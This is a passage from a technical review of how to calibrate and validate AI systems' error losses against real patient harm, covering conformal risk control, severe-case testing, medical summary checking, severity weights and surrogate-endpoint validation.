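The guarantee covers the CVaR of the losses that actually occur, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. The limit on the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, compared with 1/T for similar methods that control the mean. With the paper's constants, this limit is weak for realistic numbers of cases. For the CVaR of the worst 15% of losses, with losses between 0 and 1, the limit on the excess is still more than 0.13 after 10,000 cases, which is larger than the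 0.1 target.

The method did much better than this in experiments. With a simulated stream of increasingly toxic replies, CVaR stayed close to 0.1. In a portfolio of shares and US government bonds from 1991 to 2025, it stayed close to the target on average and rose modestly during crises such as 2008. A fixed setting was usually far too cautious. But the method needs the true loss after each case, and it becomes more cautious only after something bad has happened. That may be acceptable for a portfolio, but less so for a disease that a hospital sees twice a year.

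CVaR can still hide rare, serious harm. If the system misses all of the severe 1% of cases and no others, the average loss over the worst 20% is only 0.05. The tail has to be about as small as the severe group before the failure becomes obvious. If every miss has a loss of 1, mild misses can also fill the tail. With 5% of cases missed, the CVaR for the worst 5% is 1 whether those patients had a rash or a melanoma. To distinguish these cases, the loss must include severity weights, or the user must count the severe cases separately.

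### Testing the severe cases alone

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, measure harm separately for severe cases. Their method, Harm-Constrained Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (HC-ROCP), produces a set of possible diagnoses for a medical image and recommends an action. Before calibration, clinicians decide which diagnoses are severe and which actions would be harmful for patients who have them. For skin images, melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma count as severe, and routine follow-up counts as harmful. HC-ROCP measures harm as the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, so including more patients with harmless moles doesn't lower it.

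This differs from checking whether the set contains the right diagnosis. A set might include melanoma while the recommended action is still routine follow-up.

Two dermatologists, two ophthalmologists and one respiratory specialist wrote the definitions and cost tables. The table for chest X-rays in the COVID-19 test gives the cost of each action for each true diagnosis.

| Action | Normal | Viral pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
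|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| More testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last three diagnoses are severe, and no action is the only harmful action. Some of the entries are debatable. Antibiotics have no cost for viral pneumonia, although they don't act on viruses. Doctors do sometimes prescribe them in case there is a bacterial infection too. A COVID-19 patient who gets only antibiotics adds 7 to the cost but doesn't count as a severe-action error. Li and Yu acknowledge that nobody has validated the costs as measures of clinical value.

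HC-ROCP extends the method in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, which chooses sets and actions to limit the worst-case expected loss. When a set would lead to a harmful action, HC-ROCP adds a penalty proportional to the model's probability that the patient has a severe condition. Varying the size of this penalty and the reward for including likely diagnoses produces many candidate policies, 2,394 in the COVID-19 test.

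One third of the calibration data is used to build the candidate policies. Another third is used to test whether each policy's sets contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time. The last third is used to test whether the share of severe cases with a harmful action is within a limit of 1%, 2% or 5%. With so many tests, a policy could falsely pass one by luck, so each test must meet a much stricter standard than 95% confidence.

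The method certifies a policy if it passes both tests. If none passes both, the method reports the best available policy with a label describing the weaker evidence for it. It also tests each severe disease separately and makes no claim about any disease that fails, even if it certifies the policy as a whole.

In the COVID-19 test, for example, the selected policy made two errors in 366 severe cases. Adding one to both numbers, much as CRC reserves a loss for the new case, gives 3/367, or 0.8%, which is low enough for a report at the 1% limit. But the data can rule out only error rates above 4.69%, so the method certifies the policy at 5%, not 1%.

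### What the separate test achieved

Averaged over ten splits of the COVID-19 calibration data, severe-action errors fell from 4.68% with the original method to 0.54% with HC-ROCP, while the average penalty from the table rose from 0.391 to 1.181. In 1,000 severe cases, about 41 fewer patients would go without any action, but more people would get tests or treatment they didn't need. A policy that never chose the harmful action would have had an average penalty of 2.935.

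The other two tests are less favourable to HC-ROCP. On skin images, it reduced errors from 1.84% to 0.66%, with a cost of 1.530. Never choosing the harmful action produced no errors and had a lower cost, 1.249. On images of diabetic eye disease, neither approach made any errors, and HC-ROCP again had the higher cost, 1.705 compared with 1.415. HC-ROCP gives the doctor a set of diagnoses as well as an action, but on skin images those sets contained about six of the eight possible diagnoses.

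The separate test for severe cases is therefore probably more valuable than this way of building policies. Other methods can use it too. *Learn then Test*, applied to a simpler family of action thresholds on the same severe cases, also certified policies at 5% for COVID-19 and skin images, but none at 1%.

At the 5% limit, HC-ROCP certified its skin policy for severe cases as a whole and for melanoma, which had 302 cases, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma. The system made no errors on the 42 squamous-cell cases, but that was too few to rule out an error rate as high as 21.6%. These patients made up 12% of the severe cases, so the severe group as a whole could meet the 5% limit even if the error rate among them were about 41%. Averaging over severe cases instead of all cases therefore leaves the same problem for rarer diseases within the severe group.

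Li and Yu also checked how much the results depend on the cost table. When they halved the cost of taking no action in severe COVID-19 cases, no candidate policy met even the weakest standard in any of the ten divisions, and the error rate rose to 3.05%. Doubling the cost hardly changed the result (0.55%). The policies may have become less cautious because the halved cost of leaving a COVID-19 patient without any action is 5, less than the 6 for testing a healthy person. Halving the cost made the policies worse but didn't produce a false certificate, because the safety test counts errors without using the costs.

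In one split of the data, letting the system refer patients to a doctor reduced the average loss from 1.080 to between 0.28 and 0.40. When each referral counted as a loss of 0.3, the system referred every patient.

### How many severe cases are enough

If a system's true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 42 cases and an error rate of 5%, that chance is about 12%, so a clean record isn't surprising. To be 95% confident, the user rules out only those error rates for which a clean record would have a probability below 5%. More generally, if η is the allowed chance of a false pass, a clean record limits the error rate to

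1 − η^(1/n).

With η = 0.05, the limit is 6.9% for 42 cases, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299. The skin study's limit for 42 cases was 21.6% because it divided the 0.05 among 1,344 tests, so η was about 0.000037 for each test.

A guarantee in expectation needs fewer calibration cases, but still at least 19 for a 5% limit. Aldirawi and Guo prove that no fixed rule can avoid this minimum using only the group's own data, unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose there are 18 calibration cases and one new case, and exactly one of the 19 would be a disaster at any setting but the safest. Each case is equally likely to be the disaster, so the probability that it is the new one is 1/19, or 5.3%. When it is, all 18 calibration cases are perfect, so a rule that relaxes after 18 perfect cases exceeds the 5% limit.

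| Evidence about severe cases | Cases needed for a 5% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| CRC guarantee in expectation, no errors | 19 | 99 |
| 95% confidence in one policy, no errors | 59 | 299 |
| 95% confidence in one policy, one error | 93 | 473 |
| COVID-19 test of 2,394 policies, no errors | 242 | 1,233 |

Testing fewer policies reduces the number of severe cases needed. If Li and Yu had used the first third of their data to choose a single COVID-19 policy, they would have needed 459 severe cases for a 1% limit instead of 1,233. They had only 366, and the policy that ranked first on that third made four errors instead of two.

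### Whether to settle for the average

A clinic that sees ten squamous-cell carcinomas a year would need about 30 years to collect 299, so it might reasonably conclude that its data can support only averages. The evidence on CVaR supports the same conclusion. In the MS-COCO test by Snell and colleagues, the best limit on the mean was close to the true value, while the best limit on the tail was about twice the true value. Refusing to certify a system also doesn't show that it is dangerous. The system that Li and Yu tested had a perfect record on squamous-cell carcinoma, and withholding it from those patients could do more harm than using it.

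Controlling the average is also appropriate when the total matters and no single error is much worse than another. For example, a hospital needs the average to estimate how many corrections its pharmacist will have to make each month.

But averaging over all patients doesn't extract more information about severe cases from the same data. If severe cases make up 1% of patients, CRC needs 1,999 calibration cases to limit misses among them to 5%, and about 20 of those would be severe. Calibrating on severe cases alone takes 19. The usual 5% limit on the average requires less data only because it doesn't limit the miss rate among severe cases. A hospital that uses this limit should at least publish how many severe cases were in its calibration set and how many the system missed, so that nobody mistakes the overall figure for evidence about severe cases.

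Counting only severe cases can also make the data easier to collect. If 1% of patients are severe cases, a hospital that labels patients at random would need to label about 29,900 to find 299 severe ones. A test restricted to severe cases could use confirmed diagnoses from several hospitals' records, because the proportion of healthy patients no longer matters. The archived cases still have to resemble future ones, because a collection of large, obvious tumours would make the system look better than it is.

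If the cases don't exist, the hospital can still be cautious about the disease in question. Aldirawi and Guo's method allows a different cutoff for each possible diagnosis, and a diagnosis with too few calibration cases goes on every patient's list. If squamous-cell carcinoma has too few cases, the system can't leave it out. This adds little work if a dermatologist only has to consider one more possibility, but if every list that includes a cancer leads to an urgent referral, every patient will be referred urgently.

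## How a loss can be tested against real harm

Counting severe cases separately doesn't help if the loss counts the wrong errors. Before relying on a loss, a hospital can check for this problem in several ways. The weakest is to compare the loss labels with the judgement of experts or of the people affected. The hospital can also vary the weights to see how much the results depend on them, and follow up outputs with a loss of zero to see whether any caused harm. The strongest check is a trial that measures patient outcomes.

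Few of the losses described so far have been tested by more than a comparison of labels. CARE, a system for checking AI-written medical summaries, has undergone more testing than most.

### The two losses in CARE

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps clinicians check summaries that a language model has written from a patient's records. It flags sentences in the summary that the records may not support, and highlights sentences in the records that look important but may be missing from the summary. A clinician then checks both. GPT-5 supplies the loss labels for calibration, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini supplies the scores when the system is running.

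For invented sentences, the loss is 1 if CARE leaves any of them in the summary unflagged, and 0 otherwise. For omissions, the loss is the fraction that CARE fails to surface.

In 16 records of hospital stays, GPT-5 found 14 invented sentences and 279 omissions, or about 17 omissions per record. A single invented dose could hurt someone, and invented sentences are rare enough that a system can realistically aim to flag them all. With 17 omissions, an all-or-nothing loss would treat a system that flagged 16 of them the same as one that flagged none. Bedi and colleagues argue that missing one sentence in a long note shouldn't count as a complete failure.

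The choice of loss determines whether CARE meets its target, which was 15% for each loss. On the hospital stays, CARE failed to surface an average of 10.4% of omissions, but it left at least one unsurfaced in 63% of records. On a private set of discharge summaries, the figures were 9.1% and 93.6%. Under both losses, a missing penicillin allergy counts the same as a missing normal temperature. Bedi and colleagues could have added severity weights, but had no clinically validated ones for their data.

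CARE calibrates the first loss with the standard CRC rule. Omissions need two thresholds, one for how important a sentence is and one for how likely it is to be missing, so CARE uses *Learn then Test* with 95% confidence. Over 100 random splits of five datasets, the average loss stayed within the target for both kinds of error. But in the three datasets with the longest documents, CARE had to show 62–72% of the source sentences to meet the target, so the clinician would still have to reread most of the record.

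### Agreement with clinicians

Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, this time comparing marked sentences instead of words. In transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, GPT-5 and one clinician each marked 27 omissions and had 19 in common, so F1 was 19/27, or 0.70. GPT-5's average F1 with the two clinicians was 0.66, compared with 0.72 between the clinicians. For the hospital stays, the figures were 0.80 and 0.85. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the clinicians about omissions nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

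The F1 for agreement about invented sentences is even higher, at 0.97, but it counts agreement on the supported sentences, which make up about 95% of the total. When Bedi and colleagues counted agreement on the invented ones, F1 for the conversations was 0.56 between GPT-5 and the clinicians, compared with 0.80 between the clinicians themselves. GPT-5 found only 16 of the 32 invented sentences that one clinician marked and 13 of the 28 that the other marked.

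Bedi and colleagues then kept CARE's thresholds fixed and recalculated both losses from the clinicians' labels. CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians considered invented (73 of 83, counting a sentence twice if both clinicians marked it), but the losses were less consistent.

| Documents | Labels from | Documents with an unflagged invented sentence | Average share of omissions not surfaced |
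|---|---|---|---|
| 15 conversations | GPT-5 | 7% | 3.3% |
| | First clinician | 20% | 6.7% |
| | Second clinician | 27% | 21.0% |
| 16 hospital stays | GPT-5 | 6% | 7.6% |
| | First clinician | 12% | 9.9% |
| | Second clinician | 0% | 9.7% |

For the conversations, three of the four figures based on clinicians' labels are above the 15% target. The samples are too small to show that CARE would fail in general. If the true rate were 15%, four or more of 15 documents would contain an unflagged invented sentence about 18% of the time. Still, the second clinician's labels gave an omission loss six times as high as GPT-5's labels did for the same documents and thresholds.

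Even perfect agreement between the clinicians and GPT-5 wouldn't show that the loss tracks real harm, because both read the same text and the clinicians didn't know what happened to the patients afterwards.

### Tests from measurement theory

Psychologists have a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or depression directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the concept to AI evaluation and describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

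Content validity concerns whether a measure covers all of a concept or only the part that is easy to measure. The loss for the hospital's medicine lists lacks content validity because it leaves out wrong doses and medicines the patient has stopped taking. A team can find such gaps without data by listing the ways an output could hurt someone. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends a framework in which researchers define a vague concept precisely before they design a way to measure it. A team that takes its loss from existing code skips this step. For the hospital, "medication harm" might be defined as "an injury within 30 days from a wrong, missing or surplus medicine".

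Measures of the same thing should also agree more with each other than with measures of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often gave only weakly related rankings. The ranking from BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark of social bias, was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Sometimes a shared format, such as multiple choice, had more effect on how closely rankings agreed than a shared subject did.

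The hospital could do the same with its loss. It could rank several systems by the loss (the fraction of medicines missed), by a pharmacist's count of dangerous lists, and by average list length. If the loss ranking is closer to the length ranking than to the pharmacist's, the loss mostly measures length. This could happen because longer lists miss fewer medicines, whatever else is wrong with them.

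A weak correlation gives the hospital a reason to look at the systems on which the rankings differ and decide which ranking it believes. It doesn't prove that a loss is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks may disagree because they define the same word in different but reasonable ways.

### Changing the weights

If nobody knows the right severity weights, it helps to test how much they matter. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studies AI models that answer questions about medical images. A hospital uses a confidence score to decide which answers to accept without review. The aim is to accept as many as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%.

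They sorted 41 types of question into low, moderate and high harm, and compared three sets of weights. Each answer's weight counts towards both the error rate and the amount of work accepted. The table shows the largest share of weighted work that could be accepted using each of two confidence scores, BICR and token entropy. BICR comes from a small model trained to recognise correct answers from the main model's internal states. Token entropy measures how uncertain the main model was about each word it wrote.

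| Dataset and score | Equal weights | Weights 1, 2, 4 | Weights 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, BICR | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE, token entropy | 22.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| GMAI-MMBench, BICR | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench, token entropy | 10.9% | 12.1% | 12.4% |

The ranking of the confidence scores within each dataset hardly changed with the weights, so a hospital could choose a score before settling on the weights. The weights did affect how much work the hospital could accept. On SLAKE, a collection of questions about scans and X-rays, the steepest weights cut that amount roughly in half compared with equal weights, and by about a fifth compared with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

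Part of that fall comes from the measure's way of counting work. If BICR's threshold on SLAKE had stayed the same, the weights of 1, 3 and 9 would have lowered its figure from 34.6% to about 27.5%, because the accepted answers were mostly to less serious questions. The rest of the fall, to 19.9%, comes from having to accept fewer answers.

On GMAI-MMBench, which covers a wider range of medical images, the figures rose. The models answered 50.4% of high-harm questions correctly and 38.1% of low-harm ones, so steeper weights favoured the questions they answered best. On SLAKE, the models did worse on high-harm questions (43.3%) than on low-harm ones (79.3%). A hospital therefore can't assume that steeper weights make a system more cautious. Li and Yu saw a similar contrast when they rescaled their cost table. The error rate for COVID-19 changed a good deal, but the policy for diabetic eye disease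 made no harmful errors at any of the three scales.

These figures are upper limits, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose each threshold on the same answers they used to evaluate it. The test also can't detect when a question is in the wrong tier. A language model drafted the tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician checked them. If a question about a dangerous finding is in the low tier, it has a weight of 1 under all three schemes, so the results will look stable despite the error.

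### Asking experts for the weights

Better weights would have to come from people who know the consequences. The hospital could ask them how many patients going a week without their cholesterol tablets would be as bad as one patient going a week without insulin. The answer directly gives the ratio between the two weights. Rating each error from 1 to 10 isn't enough, because a rating of 10 doesn't mean ten times as bad as a rating of 1, but it would count ten times as much in the loss.

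The answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose a doctor considers one missed insulin prescription as bad as 20 missed cholesterol prescriptions, and one missed cholesterol prescription as bad as five missed vitamins. The doctor should then consider one missed insulin prescription as bad as 100 missed vitamins. If the doctor instead says 30, at least one of the three answers needs more thought.

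Medical researchers often collect expert opinion with a Delphi survey, in which people answer separately, see how the group answered and then answer again. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, used one to decide what trial reports should contain. The people who rated the proposed items included clinicians, statisticians, regulators and patients, with 195 taking part in the first round and 176 in the second. An item went in if at least 70% rated it critical and fewer than 15% rated it unimportant. Ten items had met this standard after two rounds, and participants at a meeting then voted on the other four.

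The same format could produce harm weights, but it would be a mistake to finish with a vote.

If half the panel gives insulin 20 times the weight of a cholesterol tablet and the other half gives it 200 times, the hospital could calibrate once with each weight rather than take a vote, which would hide a disagreement the hospital needs to know about. If both weights lead to nearly the same λ, the disagreement doesn't matter in practice. Otherwise, the hospital can use the more cautious setting or report both.

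### Reviewing outputs with zero loss

Agreement and weights both concern errors that the loss already counts. The limit on expected harm also has a second part, the harm from cases with zero loss, which CRC does not control. The only way to estimate this harm is to examine those cases directly.

Suppose the hospital runs its calibrated system on 375 new letters, and a pharmacist finds that 300 of the resulting lists have a loss of zero. A team follows those 300 patients for a month and finds that none came to harm because of the list. As with a clean record on severe cases, the upper limit on the harm rate among such lists is then about 1%, with 95% confidence. The "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, approximates this limit as 3/n, here 3/300. As a share of all 375 letters, the limit is about 0.8%.

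To turn this into a limit on expected harm, the hospital needs to know the most harm one list can cause. If that is 100 units, the uncontrolled part is at most 0.008 × 100, or 0.8 units per letter. If the hospital also uses a severity-weighted loss with a target of 0.01, and harm is never more than 100 times that loss, the controlled part is at most 1 unit. Total expected harm is then at most 1.8 units per letter. Before the review, the uncontrolled part alone could have been as high as 100 units.

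The 0.8 holds with 95% confidence for the λ in use, but the 1 holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If the hospital also used a high-probability method with 95% confidence for the 1, the total of 1.8 would hold with at least 90% confidence.

A review that finds no harm is only as reliable as its follow-up. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. If the hospital's team would notice only half of the injuries, the limit doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 units. The original limit would be about 1.2 units at 99% confidence instead of 95%, or about 1.3 at 95% if one of the 300 lists were harmful.

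Such a review can't put a useful limit on the harm from rare deaths. If a death counts as 10,000 units, the same clean result limits the uncontrolled harm only to 80 units per letter, and lowering that limit to 0.8 would require reviewing 37,500 letters. The hospital could find problems sooner by first checking the letters where harm is most likely, such as those that list a medicine the patient has stopped, but a clean result there wouldn't give a limit for all letters.

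The reviewers also need to look for harm in general rather than repeat the loss's own checklist, because the two approaches could give very different results. In the CARE study, clinicians highlighted whatever they thought was important and missing from a summary. They chose about 33 sentences per review, and only about 15% of these were omissions according to GPT-5's labels. The other 85% may reflect excessive caution or include omissions that the loss doesn't count.

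### Whether the warnings improved the summaries

Those highlights come from 75 reviews by three clinicians, who read a patient's records and a summary, highlighted missing content and edited the summary. Bedi and colleagues randomly assigned the documents so that the clinicians saw CARE's warnings in 37 reviews and none in the other 38.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE surfaced | 50.4% | 79.0% |
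| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Invented sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result is the rise in coverage from 50.4% to 79.0%, but an omission counts as covered as soon as CARE surfaces it, even if the clinician ignores it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about outcomes that cover only the part of a task that the AI makes easier, and this measure is close to being one. The clinicians' own highlighting rose by about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

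The study offers little evidence that CARE improved the finished summaries. GPT-5 relabelled 70 of them, and by those labels editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. The clinicians edited 51% of the invented sentences that CARE had flagged and 58% of those it hadn't, so the warnings don't explain the higher rate of corrections. No clinician scored the final versions. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper and used an earlier version of CARE than the one in the main tests.

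The study therefore provides no evidence about patients. An omission might do no harm because the next doctor reads the full record, and an omission shown to a clinician might still do harm if the clinician is tired and skips it. Researchers would have to track the summaries in use to learn which happens more often.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has decades of experience with measures that stand in for what happens to patients. Trials of blood pressure drugs often measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes takes years. Manyara and colleagues call blood pressure a surrogate endpoint and stroke the target outcome. They cite estimates that 20–78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition, and warn that such trials tend to be too small and short to provide much information about harms.

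A proxy loss is a surrogate in the same sense, and we could apply the same tests to it. The best-known test comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. *Informed decision‐making* explains that Prentice required a surrogate to capture all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. Once we know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome.

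For the hospital, the "treatment" could be a new value of λ. Patients whose letters have the same loss should then be injured equally often under the old and new values. The invented figures below show what can go wrong if they aren't.

| | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with zero loss | 70% | 90% |
| Injury rate among those letters | 1% | 2% |
| Injury rate among other letters | 5% | 5% |
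| Overall injury rate | 2.2% | 2.3% |

The new setting produces longer lists, which miss fewer medicines but include more that the patient has stopped. Under either setting, patients whose letters have a positive loss are more likely to be injured, so a study of either setting would find that the loss predicts harm. Yet switching to the new setting reduces the loss and increases injuries. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that meeting Prentice's criteria doesn't guarantee a causal link, because something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

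Accurate prediction is therefore not enough. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) makes this point about AI models that predict disease, some of which researchers now want to use in place of trial outcomes. *proxymate* (2026) warns that a proxy strongly correlated with the real outcome can still give biased estimates of it.

Few measures could fully pass Prentice's test. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the test may have made people too pessimistic about finding any acceptable surrogate. A more practical standard is to check across many trials whether treatments that improve the surrogate also tend to improve the outcome.

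### Comparing many changes

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this standard to products built on language models. A company can score each proposed change on a fixed set of test tasks, or release it to a random half of users and measure what they do. Schultzberg asks when the test score alone is enough to decide. The evidence is a collection of past changes for which the company measured both the effect on the test score and the effect on user behavior.

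Schultzberg proves that this property is independent of Prentice's conditions. A score can meet those conditions within every experiment without predicting which changes help users, and it can predict this perfectly without meeting them. Agreement between an AI judge and human labels doesn't establish that the judge's scores predict which changes help users either, because the judge's error rates can change with the system. In one example, the judge recognises good answers 3 percentage points less often in the new version, so a real improvement of 2 points is measured as a decline of 0.25 points.

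Even a good score would replace only some of the trials. Schultzberg imagines a customer support chatbot whose test scores explain 60% of the variation in the real effects of changes. If the company accepts a 10% risk that an approved change doesn't help users, it could approve about 14% of changes and reject 6% on the score alone, but it would still need to run trials for the other 80%.

A test on real data went worse, using 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a news site that had measured how often readers clicked on each version. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Differences in these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, and a headline's rating would have had to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale before the trial could be skipped. This isn't surprising, since a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one,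 but the ratings were precise, and no one could have detected the mismatch from them alone.

Few hospitals could assemble this kind of evidence alone. A hospital that updates its system twice a year would need a century to collect 200 changes. In simulations with 200 past changes and a 5% limit on wrong approvals, the error rate averaged 3.0% but exceeded the limit for 13% of the simulated collections. The changes must also be similar, so evidence from changes to prompts may not apply to a new model.

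The relationship can also weaken after a company starts to rely on it. Once the company approves changes without trials, it no longer sees their real effects. Schultzberg recommends sending a random sample of the approved changes to a trial anyway.

### Trials that count injuries

A hospital can still test its loss directly by randomly assigning letters to one of two settings of λ, both within the target, and counting injuries from medicines in each group. If the more cautious setting has a clearly lower loss but no fewer injuries, lowering the loss further is probably not worth the longer lists.

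Such a trial would be difficult because it would have to be large. The hospital would need about 2,300 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in injuries from 2% to 1%, and about 23,500 in each group for a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. The severe harms that matter most are the hardest to study this way. The trial would also test only one change to one system.

Manyara and colleagues advise trials that rely on a surrogate to record the target outcome as well where possible, so that later researchers can check how well the surrogate predicted it. Hospitals could similarly record both the loss and the injuries before and after they change λ or the model. Each hospital's results would be noisy, but combined they could show whether reductions in the loss tend to come with fewer injuries.
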